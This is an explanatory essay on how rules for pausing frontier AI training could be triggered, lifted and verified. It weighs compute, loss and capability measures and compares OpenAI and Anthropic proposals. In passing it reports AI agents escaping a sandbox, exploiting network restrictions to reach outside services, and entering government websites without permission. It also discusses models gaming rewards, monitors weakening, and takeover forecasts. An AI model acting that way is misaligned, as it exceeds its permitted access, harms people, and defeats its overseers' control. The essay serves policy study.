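| Acceleration factor | After several models | Depends on the baseline and on what caused the change |
| State of safety work | At any time, if the milestone is specific | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

Computing power is the easiest trigger to check in advance, since a developer has to set the chips aside. But it is becoming a worse guide to what the trained model can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trigger set at 10²⁶ would have missed them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so the limit would have to fall to a third of its value every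 year to keep catching the same ability.

A capability index includes the effects of later training, but a developer can calculate it only once the model exists. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, points out that "if-then" commitments, which promise a safeguard once a model can do something dangerous, rely on accurate evaluations. It does not think evaluations are on track for that role. The acceleration factor is the only trigger in the table that measures self-improvement directly, but it is also the last to become available, and METR's work at Anthropic produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9 from the same data.

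A rule could instead base its trigger on safety work, so that a company stops when it can no longer monitor its best model, however capable that model is. This is closest to what people worry about, but a company under pressure could easily persuade itself that its monitoring is good enough. The most discussed proposal therefore sets the limit by pretraining loss and lifts it according to the state of monitoring.

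### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model goes through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83, most of which comes from the last token.

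Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Here it is about 2.3, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, and OpenAI reports loss as "log-perplexity". The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

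| OpenAI model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The steps look small compared with the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the figures.

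### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using loss as a shared measure. The essay's central claim is that surprising new abilities come mainly from models getting better at prediction. If that is right, loss tracks general ability, so no one has to guess which abilities to test for. Loss also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research, so using it avoids the question of how much AI sped up the research, where METR's evidence was weakest.

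Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and the industry would then set another limit. The essay gives no number for the first limit, although the 0.68–0.70 range is an obvious candidate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that when readers objected to details, several OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a specific proposal.

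Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties. The figures are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. (Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the minimum is above zero.)

Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because each company's software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 240 on the same file. If one company's software splits the file into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If another's splits it into 340, its loss per token is 0.71, and that company appears much closer to a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters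 instead would remove this distortion. A harder problem is that OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set, though it would have to stay secret to keep it out of the training data.

### How quickly loss is falling

METR analyzed the published figures within two days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of models since GPT-3.5, excluding one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

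The difference in rates matters more to anyone writing a limit than the exact multiple. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A committee that drafted its rule using data up to 2025 would have expected to have years to prepare, but the limit may now be months away.

But the later line is based on less than a year of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Because the test consists of OpenAI's code, the company's growing emphasis on coding might also lower this loss more than it improves prediction in general. And a sevenfold change in loss per year does not mean that models are improving seven times as fast,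 since equal changes in loss, like equal changes in a capability index, may not reflect equal improvements.

Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. In that time its models learned to reason through long problems, but nearly all of the gain came from training after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have caught almost none of it.

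### Kaplan's reply

This is the main objection that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, though, Kaplan finds three faults with it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures from the post, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

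| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

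A company can also change its model's perplexity through the mix of training data and the format of the test, as Kaplan mentions. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once. Training a model to predict several tokens at a time also affects perplexity, and auditors might not agree on whether a company that does this is cheating or doing research.

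Kaplan's last objection is that capping pretraining but not reinforcement learning would give companies an incentive to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (post quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). This worry has some basis, because models learn to game a score when they are trained on rewards. It supports limiting both kinds of training, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for.

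Kaplan wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than rely on a single measure. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others, and evaluators working inside the companies would check it. The proposal covers the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but a drafter must still decide how to combine the measures. If any one of the three can trigger a halt and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 27%, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but then a fault in any single measure can prevent a halt. Given how uncertain each measure is, letting any one of them trigger a halt seems better for a short halt and a review, but too prone to false alarms for shutting down a company's research for a year.

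### What has to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described halts in 2026, which covered very different activities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. From September 20, OpenAI again halted training, along with evaluation and tool use, for its top models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written digest of The Verge's report. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, describes an agent that found a gap in its internet restrictions during a training task and reached public chatbot services, exposing users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without permission.

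If that account is accurate, it was sensible for the halt to include evaluation and tool use, because the danger came from running agents, and agents run during tests as well as during training. The halt must have ended, at least in part, by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and had a newer internal model to plot on its loss curve.

Anthropic paused much less of its work, and no incident prompted the pause. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research went on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the announcement but thinks it does not go nearly far enough. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but it makes sense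 that it is small, because researchers can keep finding better algorithms during the delay and use them when the large run starts.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse.

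These results suggest that a rule should halt the research that makes models better, and not one large training run. That requires a definition of such research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for one:

- Cutting the computing power spent on "capabilities activities" must substantially slow AI progress.
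- This must remain true when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety research and for serving outside customers, which spreads the benefits of the models and knowledge of what they can do. They would much rather classify a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress, but they would ignore work that uses little computing power. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

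That choice burdens safety researchers. If a team trains small models to learn how deception arises, the experiments might also reveal a better training method, so a cautious classifier would count them as capabilities work and they would compete for the same limited chips. The exemption for small workloads has the opposite weakness, because experiments that use very little computing power may produce an important algorithm.

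Dean and Larsen (2026) base a limit on this idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities work from 66% to 20%, leaving 51% for customers. If computing counts for about two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, as in one of the estimates for OpenAI, that cut would reduce total effort to about 45% of its earlier level. Progress would slow by roughly half but would not stop.

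Limits on loss have a different weakness. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company held at a fixed loss would keep discovering better algorithms that it is not allowed to use, a stock of unused progress they call an overhang. When the limit lifts, or someone breaks it, the company can quickly make up much of the lost ground, and anyone who steals the algorithms can use them without waiting. Almost every kind of slowdown creates an overhang, since a company that moves chips away from research can move them back. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because an overhang is a reason against it only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and the limits might rise gradually or never lift.

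### What lets work resume

Anthropic's halts end after 14 days or six weeks, and work resumes whether or not the company has learned anything. This makes the rule easy to follow but gives little assurance. Pachocki's condition instead depends on a result, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

That method involves reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works and looking for signs of misbehavior. In September, Pachocki warned that it is becoming less effective with the newest models (Fortune, 2026). The condition would therefore make companies replace a failing safeguard before they build a system on which it would work even less well.

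"A successor" is still too vague to settle an argument between a company that wants to resume and a critic who objects. Under a workable milestone, outside auditors might hide 1,000 acts of sabotage among an AI system's ordinary work, and the company could resume once its monitors caught at least 990. This can be checked, but it covers only the kinds of sabotage the auditors thought of, and the result means little if the system recognizes the planted cases. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim's post, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, a strict condition amounts to an indefinite halt, and companies will press for a weaker condition.

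OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a more gradual approach on November 30. They would cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as confidence in safety grows. Companies would have to show that their safeguards match each level. According to 凤凰网科技, Altman and Brockman did not explain who would enforce these rules.

### Who decides, and how they could check

Pachocki's essay doesn't name a judge either. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge, and the case for one is strong because a halt costs the company that triggers it a great deal of money, and outsiders can't reproduce a model's loss measured on private code.

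Governments have already intervened, but only in the sale of models. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A model on sale is easy to withdraw because everyone can see it, but training and internal use are hidden from public view.

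Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would regulate AI companies' internal work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the access of employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier generally. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. The wait would start when a training run ends, so nobody would have to measure whether recursive self-improvement is happening. Someone would still have to decide which models count as frontier models, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements that each fall below that threshold. The Beijing scientists' red line on systems that improve themselves without human approval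 is broader but is not law. Altman connects shared limits to an agreement with the White House in which the companies promised to develop safety standards, which also falls short of a legal trigger.

Any judge needs reliable data. Dean and Larsen describe how an outsider could verify a limit on capabilities computing:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which model, code and data it used, and which other jobs it launched.
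2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, classifies each job, and estimates how much of its hardware sits idle.
3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, its estimated error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the logs and the classifications.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would catch a company determined to cheat. The company might rent chips elsewhere that never appear in its logs, or describe capabilities work as something else. They argue that extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using its limit of 20% could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That is tolerable for a slowdown but not for a complete halt, because 6% of a large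 company's chips would still support a serious research program. Dean and Larsen also want legal penalties for false reports, starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53 and then moving to financial disclosures.

An agreement between countries would need stronger verification, because a government could help its companies falsify their logs or run an undeclared data center. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the data center and confirm what the chips are being used for, without copying the models or learning military secrets. A large training run is hard to hide from inspectors who can count chips and measure electricity, but they would have much more trouble detecting research on algorithms. A treaty could therefore probably enforce a limit on computing power long before it could enforce one on a model's loss or on new algorithms.

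### Stopping early, slowing down and stopping alone

The case for stopping now is that the danger may be close and nobody knows exactly where it begins. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait per model generation to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Even if the edge is six more generations of Claude away, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to only 12 weeks.

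In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable. He says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he worries that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He argues instead for slowing down enough that work on the risks can keep up. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for instance by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and writes elsewhere that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

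How much a slowdown helps depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose dangerous systems are 12 months away and adequate monitoring is 24 months away. Halving the pace of progress would give researchers just enough time. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's calculation would give them only about 16 months, and Anthropic's current measures would add very little time. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by that standard his proposals are too weak. Lifland thinks the problem will take many years to solve, which is longer than the US lead over China, and therefore sees no way to make the risk very small without an international agreement.

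Most of the practical resistance is to stopping alone. If a company leads its nearest rival by six weeks and pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by about six weeks, and then the rival takes the lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out.

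OpenAI nevertheless stopped by itself in September and accepted what its leaders call "a real competitive cost", so a company can resist the pressure after a serious incident. Lifland also argues that a pause would show China that the United States is serious, and he would have the US then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. A pause might instead tempt a rival to catch up, so it is important that the pause is visible and that the terms for ending it are public from the start.

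General agreement on slowing down has had little effect so far. Parekh reports that within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. The lab heads had not agreed on what would trigger a slowdown, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic both released more capable models.
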